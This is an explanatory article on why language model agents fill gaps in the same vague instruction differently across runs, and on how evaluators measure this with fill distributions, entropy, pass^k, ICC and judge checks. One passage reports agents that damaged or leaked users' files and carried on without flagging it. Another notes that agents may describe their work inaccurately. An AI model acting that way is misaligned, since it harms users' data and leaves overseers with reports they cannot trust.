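# Run-to-run inconsistency in how language model agents resolve the same underspecified instruction

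## What does it mean for an agent to fill the same gap differently?

A language model agent is a software system in which a large language model, a neural network that generates text, carries out tasks on a computer. It takes a request in ordinary language and works on it by running commands, editing files or calling other programs. Such requests often leave something open, and the agent then has to settle the open point itself or ask about it. Given the same request twice, the same agent may settle it in two different ways. This run-to-run inconsistency matters to anyone who tests or relies on agents, because a good result on one run may be weak evidence that the next will be good.

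### Agents, harnesses and runs

A language model agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, the software that turns that text into actions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two interact in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to another program, and the harness executes it and returns the result. This repeats until the turn is complete. The harness also assembles the text the model sees. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

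A run is one complete execution of an agent on an instruction, and every run starts with the same files, tools and wording. Anthropic calls this a trial, and separates its transcript (everything the model wrote and every result it received) from its outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. If a flight-booking agent finishes by writing "Your flight has been booked", that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Two runs that make the same reservation through different steps differ only in their transcripts.

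Runs of the same agent can differ because the software around the model usually picks each token (a word or a fragment of one) by a random draw, using probabilities the model computes for every possible next token. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how often less probable tokens are picked. Once two runs have drawn different tokens, the model computes every later probability from different text. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared pairs of runs token by token and found that they typically diverge within the first tokens after the shared prompt. Always picking the most probable token, which is what temperature zero means, does not fully prevent this. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the same first 93 tokens about a programming task before the runs diverged.

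Some of the inconsistency comes from the hardware. Computers round their arithmetic, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) identifies this source and a second one specific to agents, whose tools and environments may return slightly different results each time. The agent then bases its next decision on those results.

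### Gaps and fills

What the runs disagree about depends on the instruction. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements from a prompt, "such that multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible." Its example is a travel adviser built on a language model. The developer's prompt covers the task and the tone, and rules out handling bookings, but doesn't mention visas. When a user asks for a seven-day trip to China, an itinerary with a visa reminder and an itinerary without one both obey the prompt, but only the first helps a traveller who would otherwise be refused entry.

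Yang and colleagues describe how developers come to write such prompts. They start with a short prompt, add an instruction whenever they see bad behaviour, and assume that common sense will cover the rest. This method misses requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as the visa reminder, and requirements that models seldom violate but that matter a great deal when they do. The assumption has some basis, since across 60 requirements in three tasks, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases.

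*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) defines underspecification in programming tasks using set notation. A task description d has a set of feasible interpretations, I(d) = {P₁, P₂, …}, which are programs that behave differently but all satisfy d. One of them, P\*, is the program the requester wants. If I(d) has more than one member, d is underspecified and does not determine which member is P\*.

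A gap is a point that an instruction leaves open. A fill is the choice an agent makes at a gap, whether or not it mentions the choice. A fill distribution is the share of many runs that end in each possible fill. A stable fill is a fill that occurs in nearly every run.

Suppose a system administrator tells an agent, "Clean up the old log files." Log files are records that programs keep of their own activity, and they can fill the disk as they accumulate. The instruction leaves open how old a file must be and whether to delete the files or archive them. The agent is run twenty times, each time on an identical copy of the machine, with the following results.

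| Files the agent treats as old | Runs that delete them | Runs that archive them |
|---|---|---|
| older than 7 days | 2 | 0 |
| older than 30 days | 9 | 4 |
| older than 90 days | 3 | 2 |

For the age limit, the fill distribution is 10% at 7 days, 65% at 30 days and 25% at 90 days. For the method, it is 70% deletion and 30% archiving. Each gap has one fill that is clearly the most common, yet the most common combination accounts for only nine of the twenty runs. An instruction with several gaps can produce widely varying results even when the choice for each gap looks fairly consistent.

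Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sort gaps into four kinds. They arrived at the list by studying 33 simulated office tasks and noting which information, when absent, made agents fail or diverge:

- A goal gap concerns what the agent should produce, or what counts as finished. "Write the summary" leaves the reader and the length open.
- A constraint gap concerns rules and thresholds. "List top customers" could mean by revenue or by number of orders.
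- An input gap concerns the material to work from, as in "Use the latest dataset", when several exist.
- A context gap concerns background that a colleague would know: "Send the report to the team", but which team?

In the log-file request, the missing age limit is a constraint gap, and the choice between deleting and archiving is a goal gap. The request also has an input gap if the machine holds several log directories, and a context gap if auditors need last quarter's records and the agent can't know that.

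Researchers draw these distinctions differently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts inputs as part of context and separates information that an instruction states vaguely from information that it omits. Pu and colleagues call a request underspecified only if it lacks information the agent needs to succeed, and semantically ambiguous if it has several complete answers. The log-file request is probably ambiguous by their definition but underspecified by Yang's. The broader definition is more convenient for questions about consistency because, whether a requirement is vague or missing, the agent must pick something or ask.

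The kind of gap affects how easily a user notices that an agent has filled it badly. Huang and colleagues ran each of 48 tasks three times on each of twenty pairings of model and harness. With complete instructions, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and respected its restrictions in 98.7%. When the instructions omitted the goal, completion fell to 13.8%, a failure that a user would notice. When they omitted the restrictions, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs and respected the restrictions in 4.7%, but never did both in the same run. That zero partly reflects the design, because the benchmark supplies forbidden tools and scores agents on rules they were not given. But a user who forgets to mention a rule creates much the same situation, and gets back work that looks finished.

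### Randomness, open readings and misreadings

*LLM interpretation errors*, an informal note on a personal website, distinguishes three causes of unwanted agent behaviour. The first is chance, or sampling variation, which comes from the way the software picks tokens. The second is an open reading, which comes from the instruction: its wording fits several behaviours, so even a perfect reader would have to choose between them. The third is a misreading, which comes from the model: the instruction is clear and the model gets it wrong. If the administrator had written "archive every log file older than 90 days" and the agent archived the files *newer* than 90 days, that would be a misreading, because the wording doesn't allow that interpretation.

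The note reports no experiments, but academic work supports keeping the instruction apart from the sampling. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, write a model's output as y = f(P(x, θ)), where the input x and the model's parameters θ produce the token probabilities P, and the decoding step f turns those into text. Ambiguity in x has its effect before any token is drawn. (Their own tests use question answering, school mathematics and short programs, so they leave out the changing environment that an agent works in.) Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further into what the ambiguity does. They write the probability of a response y to a text x as

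P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | t) P(t | x) dt,

where t ranges over the tasks the user might have in mind. P(y | t) describes how the model would respond if it knew the task, and P(t | x) describes how far the text pins the task down. Better training can perfect the first factor without narrowing the second. Missing context works in a similar way. Their example is the question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country: a model that has memorised every release date still lacks the country. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that nobody can train this uncertainty away, because it comes from what the user left unsaid. That seems right for any single user. Training can still teach a model what most users mean, which makes wrong guesses rarer and leaves the user with an unusual intention as badly off as before.

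If the log-file agent had no sampling variation and always chose its most common combination, all twenty runs would delete everything older than 30 days. The request would still permit a 90-day limit and an archive, and an administrator who wanted the archive would get a deletion in twenty runs instead of fourteen. *Agentic systems interpret underspecified instructions*, a companion note on the same website, makes the general point that a model without sampling noise still picks one of the interpretations the text allows, and the user has no assurance that it is the right one. Misreadings would also persist, because a model with no randomness that reverses "older than" will do so in every run.

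The notes are less consistent about how sampling affects interpretation. *Execution indeterminism is a property of the sampling process* says randomness affects only how an agent carries out an interpretation, not which one it adopts. The companion note says randomness makes different interpretations appear from run to run. For agents this must be correct, since the sampling that picks one word over another can also pick "delete" over "archive". An underspecified instruction allows several interpretations, and randomness varies which one the agent adopts. This would explain a result in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), where consistency dropped most on ambiguous tasks, while the six models did not differ significantly on the same measure.

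It is harder to distinguish filling a gap from misreading the instruction. If someone asks for a function to be refactored "for readability", renaming the variables and adding comments are both fair interpretations. An agent that treats a log file as old after one hour is a less clear case, since some administrators of very busy servers would agree with it. Whether that agent filled a gap or misread a clear word depends on which interpretations one already accepts as valid.

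### Four outcomes of the log-file request

Whether runs agree is a separate question from whether they do what the requester wanted. Suppose all twenty runs delete the files older than 30 days, and the administrator had this in mind. The fill is stable and right, and she may never learn that her request had a gap. If she instead needed 90 days of logs for an audit, the same commands would be just as consistent across runs, but the fill would be wrong.

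Richter and Papadakis call these two outcomes benign and detrimental semantic collapse, and point out that an observer cannot tell them apart without independent knowledge of what the requester wanted. In one of their cases, a programming exercise asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote a function that returns the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the exercise's hidden tests accept only the largest whole number. The model's reading is arguably the more natural one, and it is "wrong" only in that it differs from what the requester intended.

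Variation can be harmless. If the log directory contains only yesterday's files and files from two years ago, limits of 7, 30 and 90 days all select the same files. On a test machine whose logs nobody will open again, it may not matter that some runs archive the logs and others delete them.

The variation between runs stops being harmless if a six-week-old file holds the only record of a serious failure. Going by the invented table, eleven runs delete the file, four move it to the archive and five leave it where it is. An administrator who tries the agent once on a copy of the machine has a 45% chance of seeing the record survive and, if it does, may then run the agent on the original.

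Clean-up jobs like this are common. The benchmark of Ji and colleagues includes deleting stale branches and clearing build caches, with instructions that identify the target by anything from an exact name to a phrase like "the old one". Among runs in which the agent acted, it touched a wrong object in 9.6% when the instruction named a unique target and in 75.1% when the reference was vaguest. These rates pool many instructions, so they don't show whether repeated runs of one instruction would pick the same wrong object. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reported incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 68% of the reports that record the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These reports can't establish how often such damage or leaks happen, and vague requests may not have caused all of them, but they do show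 that users may get little warning.

Pu and colleagues test for distinctions close to these four. They remove information from a complete instruction, run agents on the result several times and compare the end states. A removal is benign if all the runs succeed and reach the same end state, divergent if some succeed and the end states differ, and outcome-critical if none succeed. They exclude another class, the "new task", in which every run reaches the same unsuccessful end state and a language model judges that the agents did what the shortened text asks. For example, cutting "all users between 18 and 34" to "all users" creates a new task. Excluding such cases makes sense for a benchmark about missing information, but a requester who had the age range in mind would get the same wrong result every time. The classification also depends on what the evaluators check, because an end state is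 only a list of passed and failed checkpoints. If the only checkpoint for the log-file request were whether the disk had free space again, all twenty runs could count as identical.

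## How is the inconsistency measured?

To measure how consistently an agent fills a gap in an instruction, an evaluator runs the agent many times from the same starting point, records the choice it makes each time, and counts how often each choice occurs. Most of the difficulty is in keeping the runs comparable and deciding when two choices count as the same.

### From repeated runs to a fill distribution

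The evaluator first fixes the instruction's wording, the files, the tools, the model version and the harness settings, so that only the agent's own choices can vary. In the log-file example, each run needs a fresh copy of the machine, because a run that deletes the old files leaves none for the next run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the usual statistical formulas assume runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption is valid only when earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged for later ones.

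How much of the test setup to hold constant depends on which source of variation the evaluator cares about. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* used ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs had to come from the model. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, restores the same database for every run, but a second language model plays the customer and phrases its messages differently each time. Differences between runs therefore reflect the simulated customer as well as the agent. Runs can also look more alike than they are, because a model provider's servers may store a response and return it again when the same request arrives. Richter and Papadakis guarded against this by spreading their requests over separate sessions and access keys.

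Next, the evaluator extracts the fill from each run. The age limit in the log-file task is easy to find because it appears in the deletion command. Choices inside a long script are harder to spot, and the evaluator may not know in advance which ones to look for. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a method for studying data-analysis agents, extracts each concrete decision from a run's code and prose. It then groups mutually exclusive options that answer the same question into a "fork". A fork is roughly a gap, and its options are the fills. Many earlier studies sorted decisions into predefined categories, which can miss a choice that nobody anticipated.

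Fills that differ only in wording, such as "older than 30 days" and "older than 720 hours", belong in the same group. "Older than a month" is a borderline case that the evaluator needs a rule to settle. A common rule for free text, described in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025), is to group two answers together if each implies the other. A stricter rule produces more groups and makes the same agent look less consistent, so a consistency figure is hard to interpret without knowing the grouping rule.

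### Grouping programs by behaviour

Two programs can look entirely different and do the same thing, so comparing their text would overstate the inconsistency of a coding agent. Richter and Papadakis compare what the programs do. They run both on a shared set of test inputs T and put them in the same group if the outputs match on every input:

P ≡ₜ P′ if P(x) = P′(x) for all x in T.

How the programs are grouped then depends on which inputs are in T. In the exercise that asks for the maximum of a mixed list, one program might return the largest number and another the largest whole number. Both return 8 for the list [3, 8, 5], so an evaluator who tested only whole numbers would count them as one fill. The list [3, 8.5, 5] separates them, because the first returns 8.5 and the second returns 5. No finite set of inputs can guarantee that two programs in the same group behave alike on every input,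 and no general procedure can decide this for all programs.

A common way to build T is to have a language model read the task description and propose typical inputs and edge cases. Software then alters these while keeping their type, for example by changing the sign of a number or the length of a list. The quality of the inputs affects the result. Richter and Papadakis replaced the benchmarks' own tests with 1,000 generated inputs per task and measured detrimental collapse again for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On most of the underspecified benchmarks, the rate was 1.03 to 1.14 times as high as before, presumably because some programs that behaved differently on the original tests behaved the same on the generated inputs. On a set of competition problems, the rate fell by about half.

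The same reasoning applies to agents that act on a computer. Age limits of 7, 30 and 90 days give different results in a test directory with files aged 1, 10, 45 and 120 days, but the same result in one with only very new and very old files.

### Agreement, entropy and incoherence

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of runs that made the same fill. Suppose six of ten runs make one fill, three make a second and one makes a third. Ten runs form 45 pairs. The group of six contains 15 matching pairs and the group of three contains 3, so pairwise agreement is 18/45 = 0.40. Two runs picked at random are therefore more likely to differ than to match, even though a majority of runs made the same fill.

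Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. With pᵢ as the share of runs that make fill i,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which gives 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.30 bits. Identical runs have an entropy of 0, and three equally common fills have an entropy of 1.58. Researchers who study uncertainty in language models call this quantity semantic entropy when the groups consist of answers with the same meaning.

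With few runs, entropy tends to come out too low because some rare fills have not appeared. McCabe and colleagues checked this on question-answering tasks with five small open models, using an estimate from 100 samples as the reference. At ten samples, the simple formula had a larger average squared error than either of two corrected versions in all twenty combinations of model and dataset. One correction comes from ecologists, who face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. It uses the number of groups seen exactly once. In the example, one of the ten runs made a fill that no other run made, so the estimated coverage of the sample is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and the corrected entropy is about 1.53 bits instead of 1.30. Pairwise agreement does not have this bias, because its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true probability that two runs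 agree.

Both measures treat two fills as either the same or different. Pointwise incoherence, which Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) define in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, also takes into account how often the difference shows. It is the probability that two independently generated programs Π₁ and Π₂ give different outputs on a randomly drawn input X:

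I = P(Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X)).

If programs from different groups in the example disagree on one input in ten, incoherence is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. This is low even though the agent usually interprets the task differently from one run to the next, and the few inputs on which the programs disagree may be the ones the requester cares about.

Valentin and colleagues estimate incoherence by drawing two programs at random from a fixed pool for each test input. A draw can pick the same program twice. With a pool of ten, this happens a tenth of the time, so the estimate is about 10% too low. Pool size matters more than the number of test inputs. For GPT-4o on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, the share of faulty tasks that showed any incoherence rose from 40% with two programs to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised that share only from 68% to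 74%.

They also prove that incoherence is at most twice the error rate, where an error is an output that differs from the intended program's. If two programs disagree on an input, at least one is wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances. For an underspecified instruction, "wrong" can only mean different from what the requester wanted, since both programs may obey the wording. The inequality gives no upper limit on error, because identical programs have an incoherence of zero even if all of them are wrong.

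### Counting successes with pass@k and pass^k

Many evaluations record only whether each run succeeded. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs solves a task, and pass^k is the probability that all k do, each averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where one success among several attempts is of little use to the customer whose attempt failed. If c of n runs succeeded, the unbiased estimates for a task are

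pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

Suppose the requester wanted the fill that six of the ten runs made. For k = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 4/120 ≈ 0.97 and pass^3 is 20/120 ≈ 0.17. If she wanted the fill that three runs made, pass@3 falls to 0.71 and pass^3 to below 0.01. The agent's behavior is the same in both cases, so these scores depend as much on which fill the requester wanted as on how consistent the agent is.

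The two measures can differ greatly. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, the model Kimi-K3 scored 93.9% on pass@20 and 17.6% on pass^20. An average over tasks can also hide that one task became more reliable while another became less so. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds statistical tests that compare repeated runs of the same task under two conditions.

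Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure outcome consistency directly. They score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and average the scores over tasks. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in six of ten runs scores 0.04. An agent that fails all ten runs by making ten different choices gets a perfect score, because the formula uses only whether each run succeeded.

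### How many identical runs rule out a second fill?

When ten runs all make the same fill, it is tempting to call the fill stable. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely ten runs are to miss an alternative. Let ε be the combined probability of every other fill. A single run misses all of them with probability 1 − ε, and k independent runs all miss them with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. To rule out alternatives as common as ε with confidence 1 − δ, the evaluator needs enough runs to make this probability no larger than δ:

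(1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number of runs:

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up. Richter and Papadakis take this bound from Valentin and colleagues and use it to detect semantic collapse. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is as follows.

| Identical runs observed | Other fills could still make up |
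|---|---|
| 3 | 63% of runs |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if an agent fills in a missing detail the same way in ten runs, it could still fill it in differently up to about 26% of the time. Lowering that limit below 1% takes about 300 identical runs. If an agent deletes the wrong files in one run out of twenty, ten test runs will miss the problem 60% of the time.

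Showing that a fill is unstable takes far fewer samples than showing that it is stable. Richter and Papadakis's procedure generates programs one at a time and stops as soon as one behaves differently from those before it, which can happen on the second try. Only an apparently stable fill reaches the sample limit. They estimate that 300 samples for each of 378 MBPP tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten samples per task. Published studies have mostly used between 5 and 25 samples. With so few, agreement among all samples is weak evidence of stability on any single task, though the share of tasks with full agreement can still be informative across a benchmark.

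The bound assumes independent runs and correct grouping. It applies only to the exact instruction and configuration that the evaluator tested, so a new model version or a reworded request requires new runs.

### How LHAW classifies missing information

In the LHAW benchmark, Pu and colleagues derive their four classes from the number of successes and the number of distinct end states across repeated runs.

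| Class | Successes | Distinct end states |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | at least one | exactly one |
| Divergent | at least one | more than one |
| Outcome-critical | none | any number |
| New task | none | exactly one |

An instruction counts as "divergent" only if at least one run succeeds. Suppose a task has three checkpoints and three runs each pass a different one. The agent has done three different things, but because no run succeeded, the instruction is labeled outcome-critical. An instruction gets the same label when every run makes the same mistake, unless the judging model decides that the shortened text has become a new task. The outcome-critical label therefore indicates that the missing information mattered, but not whether the agent guessed consistently. Of 233 shortened instructions for simulated office work, 146 were labeled outcome-critical and 54 divergent, so the share on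 which runs differed could be much larger than 54 in 233.

The judging model is instructed to check whether all runs reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the shortened task without further assumptions. It relies on the agents' final responses, in which an agent may describe its work inaccurately.

The benign label also has a sampling problem. Pu and colleagues use three runs per instruction when they score models on the finished benchmark. By the bound above, a benign label based on three runs would be compatible with a different end state in up to 63% of further runs.

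### Which tools, and with which arguments?

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* compares the actions an agent takes across runs, which end states don't show. It measures the tools the agent calls separately from the arguments it passes to them, such as a directory or a date. Tool sequence similarity counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tool names into another's, divides this count by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. The final score is the average over all pairs of runs. Argument consistency compares the calls at the same position in two runs and divides the number of arguments they share by the number of distinct arguments across the two calls.

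Suppose two log-file runs list the directory and then delete old files from it, one with a limit of 30 days and the other with 90. The tool sequences are identical, so their similarity is 1. The listing calls match fully and score 1. The deletion calls share the directory but not the limit, so they have one shared argument out of three distinct ones and score 1/3. Argument consistency is the average of the two scores, (1 + 1/3) / 2 ≈ 0.67. If a third run archives the files instead of deleting them, the similarity between its tool sequence and the first run's is 0.5.

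Whether the agent deletes or archives therefore changes the tool it calls, while the age limit it chooses changes only an argument. In this paper's tasks, consistent tool choice predicted success but consistent arguments did not, apparently because many argument differences were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a case-insensitive search. But the formula gives that difference the same weight as the one between 30 and 90 days. An evaluator studying underspecified instructions would do better to group equivalent arguments first and then look separately at those that fill a gap in the instruction.

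Rabanser and colleagues split the comparison of action sequences into two measures, one for how often each type of action occurs and one for the order. If one run takes a backup before deleting the files and another takes it afterward, the frequencies match but the order differs, and only the first run's backup contains the deleted files. They add that varied paths may be welcome in open-ended creative work, where an evaluator can leave these measures out.

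### Separating difficult tasks from inconsistent runs

An agent with a 73% success rate might solve 73% of the tasks every time and the rest never, or it might solve every task about 73% of the time. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, distinguish these cases with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a statistic that psychologists and medical researchers use to assess measurements:

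ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which arises because some are harder than others, and σ_w² is the variance within tasks, which arises because repeated runs of the same task give different results. An agent that always solves some tasks and never solves the others has an ICC of 1.

Mustahsan and colleagues compare two agents that both succeed 73% of the time, with ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. Because each run either succeeds or fails, the total variance is about 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.197. The within-task variance is then 0.067 for the first agent and 0.138 for the second. Doubling these figures gives the chance that two runs of the same task end differently, about 13% for the first agent and 28% for the second.

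The ICC depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the agent. If an agent solves every task in a set 95% of the time, the variance between tasks is zero and so is the ICC, although the agent is quite reliable. Within-task variance measures inconsistency more directly, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside the ICC. Estimates from few runs can also be misleading. On the hardest questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the ICC for GPT-4o fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. The estimate stabilized after about 32 runs on those questions and after 8 to 16 on easier ones.

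To estimate average accuracy, the usual aim of a benchmark, they recommend running more tasks rather than repeating each task more often. With 400 runs and typical variances, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks forty times each. But four runs give almost no information about the fill distribution of any one instruction, which is what a study of a single instruction measures.

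### Hidden fills and mistaken judges

Success rates can hide different fills even when the evaluator repeats every run. If the evaluator tests the log-file task only by checking free disk space, the agent may delete different files from run to run and still have a 100% success rate, a pass^k of 1 for every k and zero within-task variance. Extracting the fill avoids this problem, but evaluators often use a language model to extract it from written reports and long transcripts, and the model's mistakes then affect the measured fill distribution.

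Even a small error rate in the judge can spoil a test of stability. Suppose an agent makes the same fill in all 300 runs and a judge mislabels 1% of them at random. The chance that the judge labels all 300 fills as identical is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a perfectly stable fill will almost always appear to have an alternative. A judge could also make different fills look the same, for instance by recording the usual choice whenever a transcript doesn't state one.

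Language model judges make overlapping mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent judges would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language model judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, ten such judges provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent ones. Hossain et al. suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find out how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

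Those examples need to come from the agent under study. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rate can depend on the runs it reads, so a rate measured on one agent does not necessarily apply to another. For example, a judge that is accurate on short transcripts might make an agent with longer ones look less consistent than it is. The paper's argument is mathematical, and it reports no tests of its protocol with live judges, but checking a random sample of each agent's runs by hand is still a sensible precaution.

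When the agent's choice leaves a trace in the environment, the evaluator does not need a judge. For example, a script can identify the age limit and method the agent chose by listing the remaining and archived log files, provided the test directory contains files of suitable ages. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for transaction agents, notes that comparing the final state of a database avoids the judge's oversights but cannot show where in a run the behaviour went wrong. Someone still has to read the transcript to find that out.

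## How often do repeated runs of one instruction differ?

Repeated runs differ even when an instruction specifies everything important, so measuring how much variation gaps add requires a baseline from instructions without them. On ordinary tasks, ten runs of one agent usually take two to four different routes, and two attempts at the same task often get different grades. Gaps in the instruction increase disagreement between runs on average, but on many vague instructions every run does the same thing.

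### Different routes on ordinary tasks

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions whose answers combine information from two passages. Each question came with ten passages, eight of them irrelevant. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a passage or finish with an answer. Four models answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

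| Model | Distinct action sequences in ten runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.7% |

These averages combine questions with very different numbers of routes. Claude took at most two routes on 155 of the 200 questions and at least four on 32, while Llama took at most two on 61 and at least four on 104. A count of routes also doesn't show how common each one is. When ten runs take two routes, two runs picked at random match 80% of the time if the split is nine to one, but 44% of the time if it is even.

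Each question has one accepted answer, so most of this variation has little to do with gaps in the instruction. Two runs can also search in a different order and reach the same answer. Even so, three runs gave the same final answer on only 54% to 65% of questions, depending on the model. Some of that disagreement is probably only in wording, because Mehta's automatic scoring also rejected correct answers over mismatches like "Pasek and Paul" against "Pasek & Paul".

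*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* looked at tasks closer to office work, such as finding a contact, booking a meeting or valuing an inventory. Six models ran each of 19 tasks ten times at a temperature of 1.0, giving 1,140 traces. Average tool sequence similarity was 0.87 and average argument consistency was 0.69, so the agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but passed them different arguments. Their closing messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

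In both studies, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model varied most, and runs also tended to diverge early. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Llama 3.3 took 3.3 distinct tool sequences per task, while the other models took 1.6 to 2.2. The same study found that 60% of first differences appeared in the first two steps. In Mehta's study, Llama's runs first diverged at the second step on about half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. An early difference matters more for an agent than for a single written answer, because every later step builds on what the first ones found.

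### Different grades for the same task

Differences in the steps an agent takes are harmless if the resulting work is equally good. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) graded the resulting work. Its 100 tasks are based on common requests to personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant for a dinner party. Each task comes with a folder of files (a median of 188), some of them outdated or contradictory. Twelve models were tested in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task in each configuration and 53,100 runs in total. A run passed only if it met every criterion for its task.

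GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, had the highest score, passing 62.5% of single attempts. In groups of three attempts at the same task under the same settings, it passed all three in 48.8% of groups, failed all three in 24.9%, and had mixed results in 26.3%. If all tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have passed all three in only 24% of groups (0.625³) and failed all three in 5% (0.375³). Much of its failure rate therefore comes from tasks that it fails repeatedly.

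When three attempts at a task include both passes and failures, two of the three possible pairs disagree. Two attempts by Astra at the same task therefore got different grades about 18% of the time. On average across all 59 pairings of model and harness, 61.2% of the groups of three attempts had at least one pass and 28.2% had three. This means 33% of the groups were mixed, and two attempts at the same task had a 22% chance of getting different grades.

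Some of these differences come from the grading. A language model judged 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it judge 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. The 22% figure therefore probably overestimates how often the work itself differed in quality, but this check is too small to show how many of the mixed groups came from inconsistent grading.

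Grades can make agents' choices look much less consistent than they are, as in the restaurant task. The user wants one place that every guest can reach, afford and eat at, along with the names of the files used to settle the budget and the timing. Across all models and harnesses, 522 of 531 attempts (98%) chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the required files.

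ShellBench may not be a baseline of fully specified requests either. The median request is 43 words long, and the median task has seven or eight grading criteria, so some requests probably leave the agent to infer part of what the user needs. The results are better read as the variation in everyday use, including any caused by gaps in the requests.

### Stable averages over unstable tasks

These differences between attempts are not visible in an overall score. Koc and colleagues found that a typical pairing's overall pass rate had a standard deviation of only 2.0 percentage points across the three attempts, roughly what independent changes on individual tasks would produce. If two attempts at a task differ 22% of the time, the variance of a single graded attempt around its task's average is about 0.11. Averaging over 300 attempts (100 tasks at three levels of effort) gives a standard deviation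 of √(0.11/300), or 1.9 points.

*SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar stability for 188 requests to improve existing Python code without changing what it does. Over five repetitions, Codex's average improvement score stayed between 12.4 and 13.4 and Claude Code's between 12.8 and 13.4. The score counts how many more coding rules the revised code satisfies. An agent could score the same in two runs by adding missing descriptions in one and missing type annotations in the other, so a steady average doesn't show that the agent handled any one request the same way each time.

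Small changes in average scores can still change a ranking when the models are close. The top three models in ShellBench were only 1.1 points apart. In Mehta's data, the best and worst models were about nine points apart, and running each question only once would have misranked the models 29.3% of the time.

### What vague instructions add

The simplest comparison is between vague and clear tasks. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* used 19 tasks, four of them deliberately ambiguous, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Tool sequence similarity was 0.79 on the ambiguous tasks and 0.89 on the other 15. Argument consistency was 0.52 on the ambiguous tasks and 0.72 on the others. These two differences partly overlap, because runs that call different tools at some step usually share no arguments there either. A more serious limitation is that the two groups of tasks involved different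 work. Preparing for meetings may invite more variation than looking up an email address, however carefully the request is worded.

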